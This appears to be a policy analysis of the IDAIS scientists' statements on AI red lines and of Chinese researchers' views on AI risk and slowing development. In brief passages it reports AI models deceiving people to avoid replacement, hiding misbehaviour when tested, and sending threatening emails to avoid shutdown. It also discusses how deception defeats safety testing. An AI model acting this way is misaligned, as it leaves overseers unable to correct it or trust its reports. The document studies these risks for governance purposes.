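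The scientists called for red lines in 2024, but they had already wanted them in 2023. At Ditchley that year, they said that if a system crossed a red line, its operators should have to shut it down at once, along with every copy. They didn't say what the lines were, or explain how anyone could shut down every copy of an open-weight model, which may be running on thousands of strangers' computers.

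The Chinese version is, if anything, slightly stricter than the English one, so there is no sign here that Chinese scientists sign strong words in English and publish weaker ones at home. In English, developers of the most advanced models "should demonstrate to regulators' satisfaction" that their systems will not cross the lines, during training as well as before release. In Chinese, they *must* prove it to obtain the regulators' approval.

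The founders signed the same statement, but in their press release comments only the two Western founders talked about what developers should have to do before they may build a system. Russell said that developers who can't show their systems are safe "cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." Yao spoke of working together for the safe progress of AI, and Zhang of investing heavily in safety research. Four short quotations can't prove much about a national difference.

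### Beijing, March 2024: the five red lines

The Safe AI Forum and BAAI hosted the second meeting in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, signed for the first time, as did Fu Ying, the former vice minister, and Xue Lan, the State Council adviser. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, and Li Hang, the head of research at ByteDance, were the first signatories from companies that build large models.

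On the second day the scientists presented their statement to senior Chinese officials and chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the start-up 01.AI. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), FAR.AI's account of the meeting. FAR.AI did not name the officials, and as hosts they would probably have sounded positive to famous guests whatever they thought of the statement.

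IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five things that AI systems must not do or be able to do:

- Autonomous replication or improvement: no system should be able to make copies or better versions of itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The line also covers building new systems that are as capable as the original or more so.
- Power seeking: no system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
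- Weapons of mass destruction: no system should substantially help anyone to design them, or violate the biological or chemical weapons convention.
- Cyberattacks: no system should be able to carry out attacks on its own that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm".
- Deception: no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it would or could cross any of the other lines.

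The signatories called this list incomplete and said they would build on it at future meetings, but the Venice and London texts add no items to it.

All five lines sound clear but are hard to apply to particular cases. The line on self-improvement permits a laboratory to have AI systems write most of the code for training the next model if engineers review the changes and start the training run, because humans both approve and assist. If the engineers instead told a team of AI agents to produce a better model and left them alone for a month, they would have given explicit approval but no assistance. The text requires both, so the laboratory would have crossed the line even if the agents did exactly what the engineers wanted. Most real cases will fall between these two, and the text does not define how much assistance is enough. For example, an engineer who approves a thousand changes without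 reading them arguably provides neither approval nor assistance.

The words "be able to" cause more trouble. On a strict reading, they rule out any model that *could* improve itself unaided, even if its developer never lets it. On a loose reading, developers only need safeguards that stop the model from doing so without approval. The loose reading doesn't work well for open-weight models, because the developer can't control what other people approve. It is also unclear whose approval counts. If any user can give it, the line hardly restricts a company that publishes its weights. If only the developer or a regulator can, publishing the weights of a sufficiently capable model would itself be a violation. This matters more for Chinese developers than for American ones, because so many Chinese developers publish their weights.

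The difficulty with power seeking is the word "unduly". An agent might give itself administrator rights on a server, without permission, to finish a routine job. Another agent might gain much more influence by making its owner a fortune on the stock market, as the owner instructed. The first case is closer to what worries safety researchers, but the second could matter far more.

Whether a system "substantially" helps with weapons depends on what people could do without it. By April 2026 the London signatories were citing controlled studies in which AI substantially helped people write virology protocols, compared with using the internet alone. A laboratory protocol isn't a weapon design, so these systems may not have crossed the line, but a system can get very close to it by becoming good at ordinary medical research.

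The line on cyberattacks looks the closest to being crossed. The London signatories also wrote that frontier systems can find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. The best American models completed most of the simulated attack on a company network that British and American government testers set them. The simulation caused no financial loss, and a person chose the target. But the line concerns what a system is able to do, and it would be hard to argue that the best models of 2026 have not crossed it.

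The line on deception has a logical problem. If a system consistently misleads its designers about its abilities, they see reassuring test results. If they do find evidence of deception, the system has not misled them consistently. The signatories put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show through rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs that their systems will not cross the lines. They also wanted researchers to work out how to measure each line before any system came near it. That order is sensible, but AI capabilities have advanced faster than the work on measurement.

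### How the Beijing signatories wanted to enforce the lines

The signatories wanted every government to immediately start registering models and training runs above some threshold of computing power or capability. Governments would then know which advanced systems exist on their territory and have the means to restrict dangerous ones. Registering training runs matters because a government that learns of a model only at release is too late to stop it from being built.

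Regulators in each country would adopt requirements that match a global standard, and international auditors would check whether they had. Countries that failed the audit would lose access to global markets. Because the auditors would judge a country's rules and not each company's product, weak rules in Beijing would hurt even a careful Chinese developer, giving it a reason to lobby for better ones. The threat is less effective against companies that give their models away, because a government can stop its businesses from buying a foreign service much more easily than it can stop them from downloading a file. Washington and Beijing would also have to let foreigners assess their domestic regulation, and neither has shown much willingness to do so.

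The Beijing signatories repeated the Ditchley demand that developers and government funders put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety. This demand comes closer than anything else in the text to slowing AI development. A laboratory that spends 100 million dollars on research, almost none of it on safety, could meet the target by moving about 33 million away from making its models more capable. But it could also raise its budget to 150 million and spend the extra 50 million on safety, without slowing its capabilities work at all.

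Companies don't need a treaty to meet the one-third target for safety spending. Zhang Peng could have adopted it at Zhipu on his own, so Zhipu's safety budget would be a better test of whether he meant what he signed than anything he has said since. Later statements dropped the target. In Venice six months later, the signatories asked for funds that would grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research, and the London text has no figure.

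### Venice, September 2024

The third meeting, from 5 to 8 September 2024, was mostly about enforcement. The Safe AI Forum organised it with the Berggruen Institute, an American think tank with a house in Venice. The signatories included Tang Jie of Zhipu, Sam Bowman of Anthropic, and Ong Chen Hui, a senior official of Singapore's media and technology regulator. The scientists presented their proposals to Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and other policy experts, who joined for the later part of the meeting. None of the accounts mentions a serving Chinese official.

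IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) borrows much of its method from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where the operator has to argue that a design is safe before using it. For AI it would work roughly like this:

1. Experts set early-warning thresholds, which are levels of capability at which a model may be close to crossing a red line.
2. A model below the thresholds needs only limited testing.
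3. For a model above them, the developer writes a safety case, a quantitative argument that would convince the scientific community that the system is safe.
4. Independent auditors check the developer's claims, with access to its staff, systems and records.
5. After release, the developer keeps monitoring the model, and automatic checks shut it down if someone runs it under conditions the safety case did not cover.

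The signatories added that states *could* forbid a developer to train such a model further, or to release it, until independent experts had approved the safety case. This is the closest any IDAIS text comes to a stop on development. The signatories probably chose "could" deliberately, since a few lines earlier they wrote that states *should* make regular testing compulsory. They may all have agreed on testing but not on halting a training run.

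They also wanted national safety authorities to meet in an international body, agree on how to report incidents, and define "tripwires" that would trigger an emergency response. They proposed funds for research on verification, so that one state could check another's claims about its training runs without learning its secrets. Possible methods include independent audits, tamper-proof records in software, and mechanisms built into AI chips. Such methods would be the equivalent of the seismic stations that American scientists set up in Kazakhstan in 1986. Any mutual slowdown would need verification of this kind, and the Venice signatories deserve credit for saying so when most discussion of AI safety was about testing a company's own products.

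But they asked states to treat safety as an area of cooperation "distinct from broader geostrategic competition on development of AI capabilities". This assumes the competition will continue. The request is realistic because a government can agree to it without giving up any of its ambitions.

FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) quotes Zhang Yaqin as claiming after the meeting that many governments, including China's, had used the IDAIS statements as a reference for their policies. Zhang is a founder of the series, so he is not a neutral judge of it. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, supports a milder claim, that the Ditchley and Beijing statements informed later negotiations between governments. Negotiators may well have read the statements, but this doesn't show that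 the statements changed what any government wanted from the negotiations.

### Shanghai, July 2025

The fourth meeting took place in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, just before the city's annual World AI Conference. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute partnered with the Safe AI Forum. Participants concentrated on deception by AI systems. The Ditchley statement had described loss of control as a serious risk from future systems, but the Shanghai signatories wrote that some existing systems had shown "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter about the conference, found most of the statement familiar and identified the claim about existing systems as new.

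The signatories wanted developers to evaluate advanced models rigorously, have testers attack them, and monitor them before and after release. They also wanted an international body to coordinate "global verifiable red lines", and research into systems that are safe by design.

The Shanghai red lines concern actions that an AI system must never take, while most of the Beijing ones concern what a system is able to do. A developer can respect a line on behaviour and still build a system with a dangerous ability, as long as the safeguards hold. Such a line is easier for governments to accept and restricts development less. Inspectors could also test for compliance more directly, but their tests would reveal little if systems behave well only while someone is watching, which is what worried the participants.

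As in Beijing, the scientists afterwards presented their statement to senior Chinese officials and technology executives. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* names none of them. Two other meetings that Hinton had on the same trip are better documented. Hinton, Yao and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt met Chen Jining, who runs the Communist Party in Shanghai and sits on the Politburo, the group of 24 officials at the top of the party. Hinton also met Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology. Both officials used the standard formula that China cares about development and safety. Concordia AI thinks that Hinton probably raised loss of control, but the official summaries do not specify which risks they discussed. The scientists therefore have access to very senior people, though what those people took from the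 conversations is unknown.

### London, April 2026

The Safe AI Forum and Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative hosted the fifth meeting at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. All four founders signed the declaration, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The full text is in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a Chinese article whose title roughly means "preventing AI-driven attacks from causing large-scale harm to society". Neither institute mentions a meeting with officials.

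This statement focuses on terrorists, criminals and lone individuals who use AI as a weapon. The signatories predicted that within a year, people with very few resources would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that only states can manage today, and that biological attacks would come later. The cyberattack prediction can be checked by the spring of 2027, whereas the Ditchley statement spoke of "coming decades". Loss of control, the main subject in Shanghai nine months earlier, appears near the end as one of the broader risks ahead.

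The new subject is appealing because neither Washington nor Beijing wants a criminal gang to switch off its power grid, and they can cooperate against such a gang without settling which of them should lead in AI. The signatories wrote that the United States and China have a particular responsibility to coordinate, and the Chinese version names both countries just as plainly.

Many of the recommendations would fit any cybersecurity plan, such as protecting critical infrastructure, sharing information about threats and replacing old software. Others would affect AI developers directly. Governments and developers would agree on thresholds of cyber capability, and any model that exceeded one would be tested and its release delayed. During the delay, trusted defenders would get early access to the model to repair the flaws it finds. The signatories wanted these arrangements set out in a "legal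 compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". On biology, they asked developers to remove the most dangerous knowledge from the training data of open-weight models, and asked governments to require DNA synthesis companies to screen their orders.

This is harder on Chinese companies than the earlier statements were. The signatories wrote that delays matter especially for open-weight models, since nobody can undo their release. Open weights are a large part of how Chinese developers compete. Yao and Zhang signed a demand for legally binding delays that would fall heavily on their own country's industry, and Tsinghua published it in Chinese on its website. They would have had little reason to do that if the aim was only to make China look good, so it is somewhat better evidence of sincerity than the Beijing signatures, though only of Yao's and Zhang's.

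The English and Chinese versions give different figures for what is at stake. The English text has "trillions of dollars and millions of lives", while the Chinese has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The Chinese estimate is therefore about ten times lower for money and ten times higher for lives. This is more likely a translation error than deliberate.

### Why a red line is not a slowdown

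In the IDAIS statements, the scientists asked for prohibitions and for conditions that developers must meet, but not for a pause in AI development or a general slowdown. Over time, the strictest condition has moved from training towards release.

| Meeting | Strictest condition on developers | When it applies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ditchley, 2023 | Show regulators that the system will not cross red lines | Training and release |
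| Beijing, 2024 | Prove that the system will not cross the five lines | Development and release |
| Venice, 2024 | Win experts' approval for a safety case (optional for states) | Further training and release |
| Shanghai, 2025 | Evaluate, attack and monitor the model | Before and after release |
| London, 2026 | Test the model and delay its release above a cyber threshold | Release |

A laboratory can delay a model's release and still make rapid progress, because it can use the unreleased model to build the next one.

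Some signatories may have wanted a slowdown even though the statements don't call for one. Bengio, Russell and Zeng Yi had all signed the open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause on training the most powerful systems. A consensus statement contains only what every signatory will accept, and there is no public record of who was reluctant to call for a slowdown. It may have been the Chinese participants, the people from companies, or Western scientists who thought a pause was unrealistic.

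A red line limits what developers may build, while a slowdown limits how fast they advance. The difference matters a great deal to a country that is behind. Suppose, for example, that China is six months behind the United States, both advance at the same speed, and American developers are a year away from a red line.

If both countries respect the red line, the Americans reach it after 12 months and stop, and the Chinese do the same after 18 months. China then has caught up, at least in the ability that the line restricts, without having to slow down before reaching it.

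If both countries halve their speed instead, China stays just as far behind in capability, but its lag in time grows to 12 months because the same distance takes twice as long to cover. If only the United States halves its speed, China catches up after 12 months.

A Chinese government that cared only about catching up would be happiest with a unilateral American slowdown, would be content with a red line, and would dislike a mutual slowdown. A Chinese government that feared losing control of AI might support all three. Either kind of government would be glad to see its scientists sign a statement about red lines, so the signatures are poor evidence of which kind China has, and no evidence that it would match a unilateral American slowdown.

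The red line on self-improvement is a partial exception. If governments enforced it strictly, laboratories could not hand their research over to AI systems, and progress would slow immediately at those that use AI most heavily. An official Chinese proposal for a strict and verifiable version of this line would therefore be much stronger evidence of support for a slowdown than general support for red lines is. The Beijing text isn't such a proposal, because the signatories left open how much human assistance the line requires.

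### The Chinese signatories and their employers

The lists for the first four meetings contain 44 signatures from 25 people at Chinese institutions. The table counts each person once per meeting, under one employer. It counts Tang Jie under Zhipu and Huang Tiejun under BAAI, though both are also professors, and Fu Ying under Tsinghua, though the lists give no employer for Fu. It excludes Chinese scientists who work in Europe. The count stops at Shanghai because the text of Tsinghua's reports on the London meeting names only Yao and Zhang Yaqin as Chinese signatories.

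| Employer | Ditchley | Beijing | Venice | Shanghai |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tsinghua University | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| BAAI | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Peking and Fudan universities | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| CAICT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Zhipu, ByteDance and StepFun | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Other companies and organisations | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
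| Total | 4 | 13 | 12 | 15 |

Tsinghua accounts for 17 of the 44 signatures, and Yao and Zhang signed every statement. However, eight of the 15 Chinese signatories in Shanghai had not signed any earlier statement, so the group is less closed than this suggests. Because the same organisers invited these eight, their signatures are not independent evidence either, but they do show that the organisers could still find new people in China willing to sign.

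The two most interesting newcomers work for CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank. Wei Kai directs its AI institute and chairs a working group of the industry alliance that CAICT manages. Hu Naying leads that alliance's work on governance. Neither can make rules, but both work for the government more directly than a Tsinghua professor does. Their superiors very likely knew that they were signing. Of all the signatures in the table, these two are the most likely to reflect official opinion.

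Only four of the 25 people worked for companies that build leading models: Zhang Peng and Tang Jie of Zhipu, Li Hang of ByteDance, and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of StepFun. A signature with a job title next to it doesn't commit the employer to anything. None of the four lists includes anyone from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent or Moonshot. DeepSeek and Moonshot made two of the strongest Chinese models of 2026, so their absence is a serious gap for anyone predicting what Chinese developers would do. The lists don't show whether anybody asked these companies to sign, or whether they refused.

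American companies are no better represented. Bowman of Anthropic, who signed in Venice and Shanghai, is the only employee of a leading American AI developer on any of the four lists. Dan Hendrycks, who signed in Shanghai, advises Elon Musk's company xAI but runs a separate nonprofit. Nobody from OpenAI or Google DeepMind has signed. The statements therefore give a Chinese analyst almost no evidence of what American laboratories would do in a slowdown.

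## What leading Chinese researchers say on their own

The joint statements don't show which Chinese signatories would have preferred a stronger text and which a weaker one. The signatories' own speeches and interviews better show what each of them thinks. The audience also matters, because a scientist who warns foreigners in English about human extinction may be helping China look responsible, while a speech in Chinese to a Chinese audience is unlikely to have that purpose.

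Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a newsletter article about three prominent scientists, relies mostly on Chinese speeches and articles that nobody promoted abroad. It concludes that the scientists' warnings are very unlikely to be a show for foreigners. It also suggests that some experts may talk about the dangers of AI because they want to belong to a worldwide circle of far-sighted technologists, which is more likely when their interest is recent and shallow.

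Translation also causes problems, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) cautions Western researchers and developers against concluding that the two sides' views on AI safety are converging. For example, Andrew Yao said at the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI had made data security 100 times harder to manage, according to TMTPost's *Advent of AI Makes Managing Data Security 100 Times Harder*. His warning was about *anquan*, but it had little to do with losing control of AI.

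### Zeng Yi and Andrew Yao, abroad and at home

Of the well-known researchers, Zeng Yi has warned about AI risk most consistently. In May 2023, two months after the pause letter, he signed a statement on extinction risk. That July he warned the UN Security Council about extinction, adding that humanity had given superintelligence no practical reason to protect people and that finding one might take decades. In a March 2024 interview quoted by MIRI, he said that a superintelligence would see humans the way humans see ants.

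Zeng says much the same at home. In early 2026 he gave an interview to Peng Fei, a commentator at the People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper. China Daily then published excerpts in English on 12 February as *Superintelligence development* (2026), subtitled "Better slow than sorry". Peng and Zeng's Chinese text, *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is watching superintelligence"), is more alarming. In it Zeng describes research in which leading language models deceived people to avoid being replaced, and hid their misbehaviour when they noticed they were being tested. He also names failed alignment and loss of control as the core risks. The English excerpts omit both passages, perhaps only to save space, but keep a warning about catastrophic consequences.

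The English version ends with Zeng's advice that it is "better to slow down a bit" and lay a solid foundation for safety. He adds that countries with advanced AI, which presumably include China, have a greater duty to prevent reckless development of superintelligence. But he doesn't say how much to slow down, or whether China should do so if the United States doesn't, and he praises China's own governance initiatives.

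Yao's position is harder to summarise, because his emphasis changes from one occasion to the next. In June 2025 he spoke in Chinese about "existential risks" from large models, giving the example of a model that sent threatening emails to company executives to avoid being shut down (Daniel Fu, 2025, *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism*). A month later he told a business news service that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people in every area, was arriving faster than expected. *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* (Jin, 2025) reports that he was concerned because AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithms. Computer scientists can often prove that a conventional sorting program will work on every input, but nobody can do that for a large language model. Yao still thought that people everywhere could live better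 if governments got safety right.

In July 2026, at the same annual conference in Shanghai, Yao sounded like an optimist. He warned that universities and researchers had to adapt quickly to AI or lose their place at the front, as Wang (2026) reported in *知名院士，发出警醒* (roughly, "Famous academician sounds a warning"). Hu (2026), in *姚期智：如果未来5-10年量子AI登场，人类将获得全新的认知工具*, summarised the lecture he gave the next day on the power and limits of AI. Yao argued that AI is still a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, so it can't solve the halting problem, which is to decide for every possible program whether it will ever stop. He also said that encryption with firm mathematical foundations can withstand any computer attack, including one by AI. In his view, safe and controllable governance depends on understanding such limits.

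These limits are not very comforting. People can't solve the halting problem either, and an AI system doesn't need to solve it to deceive its developers. The encryption Yao mentioned is secure only if a certain mathematical problem is too hard for any efficient program, which nobody has proved, and an attacker who steals the key doesn't need to break the encryption. Yao knows all this, and three months earlier he had signed the London declaration on AI-driven attacks. He talked about science because the forums were about science. Someone who read only these two reports would badly misjudge his views, as would someone who read only the quotations that Western safety organisations collect.

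### Different remedies for the same worry

At the end of July 2026 the People's Daily published an interview with Xue Lan, which the newsletter Pekingnology translated. Xue divided the risks of AI into misuse, loss of control and effects on society as a whole, and called loss of control the most concerning. He said the first two had already begun to appear. He also mentioned, unprompted, that a growing number of people in the industry were asking whether it was time to pause.

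The interviewer then asked whether a pause could work. Xue did not say yes or no, but he agreed that the stage at which AI keeps improving itself without human engineers "must be avoided". This is close to the Beijing red line on self-improvement and, like the red line, does not call for a general slowdown. Xue also said that no other country guides AI as proactively as China, and that there was little reason to expect more from the United States at present. Some praise of this kind is probably necessary to discuss a pause in the People's Daily. If he meant it, though, he has less reason than Zeng to ask his own government for something new.

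Huang Tiejun, who chairs BAAI, has been thinking since at least 2015 about machines that surpass people. He signed the pause letter in 2023, and in a mid-2025 interview he credited it with delaying GPT-5. Logogram finds this implausible because OpenAI had released other major models in the meantime. But in the same interview Huang said that the right response to a sharp spear is a stronger shield, not a blunter spear, meaning that developers should speed up work on defences rather than limit AI capabilities.

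The image of the spear and shield fits some risks better than others. Better software security protects people from criminals who use AI to attack software. But when a system could escape its developers' control, they need the shield before they build the system, and development has to wait if the shield takes longer. Huang has also called for as much investment in handling risks as in development, though he doubted anyone would manage it. Logogram points out that his own academy falls far short of this and produces little safety research.

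Zhou Bowen directs Shanghai AI Laboratory, which has one of China's largest groups of safety researchers. In 2024 he proposed a "45-degree law", under which AI safety and AI capability should advance equally, following a diagonal line on a graph of one against the other. Taken literally, the law would require a laboratory to slow down whenever its models' capability grew faster than their safety, until safety caught up. But there is no agreed unit for either axis, and the angle of the line depends on the units, so any laboratory can put itself at 45 degrees by choosing a convenient scale. Zhou mostly presents the law as a reason to do more safety work, and he has also suggested warning lines and red lines.

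Zhang Bo, who helped found AI research at Tsinghua in 1978, thinks intelligence conflicts with control because a machine needs some freedom to be intelligent. He has said that people will lose control of machines that surpass them and that such machines "should be restricted and regulated". He has a commercial interest in the subject as chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products. Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the party's Politburo on AI three months earlier, warned the 2025 Shanghai conference that AI might exceed human control once it runs its own training. According to Concordia AI, he also said that rushing AI into use may give a company or country a temporary advantage but would probably weaken human oversight. This is close to an argument for slowing down, though Zheng apparently didn't draw that conclusion.

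Zhang Yaqin has issued his warnings mainly through the joint statements and the dialogues he co-founded, so they add less independent evidence. One speaker in a Chinese discussion translated by ChinaTalk claimed that 95 percent of research spending on nuclear power goes to safety, and asked whether the share for AI, which might also cause human extinction, should be 10 or 15 percent. The Beijing signatories had asked for more, at least a third.

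The table sorts these views by three questions that people often treat as one. It covers what each person has said alone or signed as an individual. A dash means the person's answer is unclear from the remarks described here.

| Person | Is loss of control a real risk? | Should the state restrict frontier models? | Should anyone slow down? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zeng Yi | Yes | Yes, with international rules | Yes, "a bit" |
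| Xue Lan | Yes, the most concerning one | Yes, companies can't decide alone | Avoids the question of a pause |
| Andrew Yao | Yes | Yes, including legally binding delays to releases | – |
| Huang Tiejun | Yes | Signed the call for red lines | Yes in 2023, prefers defences in 2025 |
| Zhou Bowen | Yes | Suggests red lines | Only if safety falls behind, on a literal reading |
| Zhang Bo | Yes | Yes, for machines that surpass people | – |

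Everyone in the table answers yes to the first question, and most want some kind of restriction, but only Zeng clearly wants to slow down and has kept saying so. The others' views are consistent, because someone can believe that AI might escape human control and also that better defences will prevent it, or that the danger is still 20 years away. Huang's forecasts for AGI have stayed close to 2045. Someone who expects large benefits from AI will also need a strong reason to wait for them. In 2024 Yao said that world output could rise tenfold if AI made everyone ten times as efficient.

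### People who doubt the danger or the motive

Some prominent Chinese researchers think the discussion starts from an exaggerated idea of what language models can do. Mei Hong, a Peking University professor and former president of the China Computer Federation, complains that people take isolated successes out of context and promise too much. Zhu Songchun, who heads a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, calls the field exciting on the surface but chaotic in substance, and thinks large models have crowded out basic research. Fu also quotes Sun Weimin, the chief engineer of China's internet regulator, who said in April 2025 that large models were overhyped and far from real tools of production. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so some of these people may have changed their minds.

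CSET's *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* examines research behind the claim that large language models won't lead to general AI, and urges Americans to take China's alternative projects seriously. A related view is that general intelligence will need experience of the physical world. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) quotes Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who finds that Chinese scientists tend to expect AGI to come through robots and physical feedback, while Silicon Valley expects software to improve itself very quickly. Qian suspects that each side imagines the future that suits its strengths, which are factories for China and chips for the United States.

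People who expect gradual progress through robotics will see less need for an emergency slowdown in software development. They might also readily agree to limits on training large language models, because they think the important work is happening elsewhere. An agreement that limited only the largest training runs would hardly affect their work.

Dong Ting, a researcher at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), raised a different objection, about motives, arguing in September 2025 that defining AI risk has itself become a field of international competition. In an essay published by CISS, Dong writes that AI differs from nuclear weapons because nobody can measure its danger in a way that convinces everyone, so countries can stress the risks that suit them. In Dong's account, the American emphasis on existential risk from frontier models puts Silicon Valley at the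 centre. In *AI's greatest risk*, a version of the essay published in the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, Dong adds that this makes American companies both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it.

Dong is right that American companies gain influence when governments regard their models as uniquely dangerous, but this doesn't show that the danger is imaginary. Chinese scientists with no stake in those companies have reached similar conclusions about the danger. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Dong's own centre, is more hopeful than Dong. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao argues that instability from AI-enabled cyber operations or biological research in one country can spread to others, so the two governments should discuss it at a high level. If officials in Beijing think more like Dong, they may treat an American proposal to slow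 down as an attempt to keep China behind. The scientists' warnings then wouldn't help much, because the disagreement would be about American intentions rather than AI.

### The heads of the companies

Company leaders talk more about building AGI than about the danger of losing control of it. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek keeps a low profile, and one of the clearest accounts of his aims is a transcript that leaked from a closed investor meeting in May 2026. Thompson says Liang comes across in it as devoted to building AGI. Martin Chorzempa, an economist, told Thompson that Moonshot has the same goal and that other Chinese companies have talked on earnings calls about trying to unleash recursive self-improvement. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's annual conference in Hangzhou that AGI was only a starting point and the ultimate aim was superintelligence.

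The speakers may have these ambitions and still take the risk seriously, since OpenAI and Anthropic have long combined similar ambitions with warnings. Zhipu is the clearest Chinese example. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, and its founder, Tang Jie, have both signed IDAIS statements, and Tang also forecast that China would match Anthropic's best model in 2026. Apparently neither sees a contradiction between asking for rules and racing until they exist.

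Chorzempa thinks Chinese companies see themselves as fast followers who expect to build on the hard work American laboratories are doing on alignment and security. If he is right, a Chinese founder could take loss of control seriously and still spend little on preventing it. The founder would also have less reason to slow down when the Americans did, as long as the Americans used the time for safety research and published the results.

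### What surveys can add

Quotations from a dozen famous people can't show how common their views are. There seems to be no recent, representative survey of Chinese AI researchers to show this either. The three closest surveys are small, old, or not limited to Chinese AI researchers.

| Survey | Who answered | On the danger | On development |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May to July 2021 | 1,032 people, 29% of them in AI | 68% said strong AI poses an existential risk | 77% said it should be developed |
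| April 2023 | 566 people in various fields | No comparable figure | 33% for a six-month pause, 31% against, 30% thought it wouldn't work |
| April 2024 | 1,028 students at two elite universities | 17% agreed that AI could threaten the human race | 35% for a six-month pause, 43% against |

The 2021 survey in *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) is the most relevant because it included 63 experts with honours from Chinese scientific societies or BAAI. Of these experts, 72 percent said that strong AI, meaning AI at or above human level, poses existential risks to humans, and 79 percent said it should be developed.

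At least 30 of the 63 experts must have believed both that strong AI threatens human existence and that people should build it, because the percentages match 44 out of 61 experts who answered the first question and 49 out of 62 who answered the second. In the full sample, the minimum overlap is about 45 percent. This is the best evidence that concern about extinction doesn't automatically lead to opposition to development, though "should be developed" is compatible with developing it slowly. Most respondents also thought strong AI was unlikely before 2050, so the danger must have seemed remote. The survey's questions were about strong AI, which most experts wanted built, although Fu cites it as showing that most experts have negative attitudes to large language models.

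International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023) reports on a survey done in April 2023, within days of the pause letter. It found that 27 percent of respondents wanted to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, and a further 6 percent wanted to pause all research on large models. Those who worked on large models were more hostile to the idea, with 46 percent against a pause. Yet 81 percent of them supported a mandatory framework for ethics, safety and governance for every large model used in social services. That is a mild demand, much easier to support than a halt to one's own work. The percentages are consistent with a group of only 70 people, so a few different answers would change them noticeably.

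In the survey, 30 percent thought a pause wouldn't be effective. Some respondents wrote that truly stopping was impossible, or that the call for a pause was just for show. People with these views might support a slowdown that inspectors could verify, or they might use the difficulty of stopping as an excuse to keep going. The survey didn't ask what they would want if everyone else really stopped.

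Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned students, not researchers, at Tsinghua and Peking University, where many future researchers and officials study. About 35 percent supported a worldwide pause of at least six months. Only 17 percent agreed that AI could eventually threaten the human race, so at least 18 percent supported a pause without agreeing that it could. People can want to slow down because of surveillance, misinformation or inequality, and believing that AI could threaten humanity doesn't commit someone to supporting a pause. Sixty-one percent rejected the claim that AI would develop safely without cooperation between China and the United States.

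The survey that found 68 percent asked people to assume AI at least as capable as humans, while the one that found 17 percent asked about AI in general. The samples were also very different, so the fall doesn't show that concern collapsed between 2021 and 2024. Comparisons with other countries have the same problem. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that 3 percent of the researchers it surveyed were *most* worried about out-of-control AI threatening human existence, but a respondent could consider the threat real and still worry more about something else.

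Who ran the surveys may also have affected the answers. Zeng, one of China's most outspoken advocates of caution, co-wrote the first two. His team spread the 2021 questionnaire partly through its own contacts on the messaging app WeChat, which may have attracted people who shared its interests. The students had to give their WeChat IDs to be paid, and Corvino and Li acknowledge that people in an authoritarian country may give the answers they think are expected. This is a bigger problem for the questions on regulation and cooperation with America, where the popular answer matched the government's position, than for the question about a pause.

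### Who gets heard abroad

The first four IDAIS statements had 25 Chinese signatories. This is almost no evidence of what Chinese researchers in general think, because organisers could have found 25 worried scientists even if only one researcher in a thousand agreed with them. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) describes the Chinese scholars who have raised existential risks as an influential minority. According to Singer and colleagues' study for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Chinese interest in the subject began with a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. International surveys don't solve the problem of representativeness. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, but only 17 reported being from Asia, compared with 91 from North America.

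The researchers who get heard have been selected at several stages. Western organisers look for scientists who share their concern, and find it easier to invite those who speak good English and have worked abroad. Yao taught at American universities for decades, and Zhou spent more than ten years at IBM in the United States. A sceptic such as Mei Hong, who thinks that large models are overrated, has no obvious reason to attend a conference on their catastrophic risks. Journalists and advocates then quote the most striking sentences. Even Logogram, which set out to cover scientists whom Western media had neglected, chose three of the most vocal on safety.

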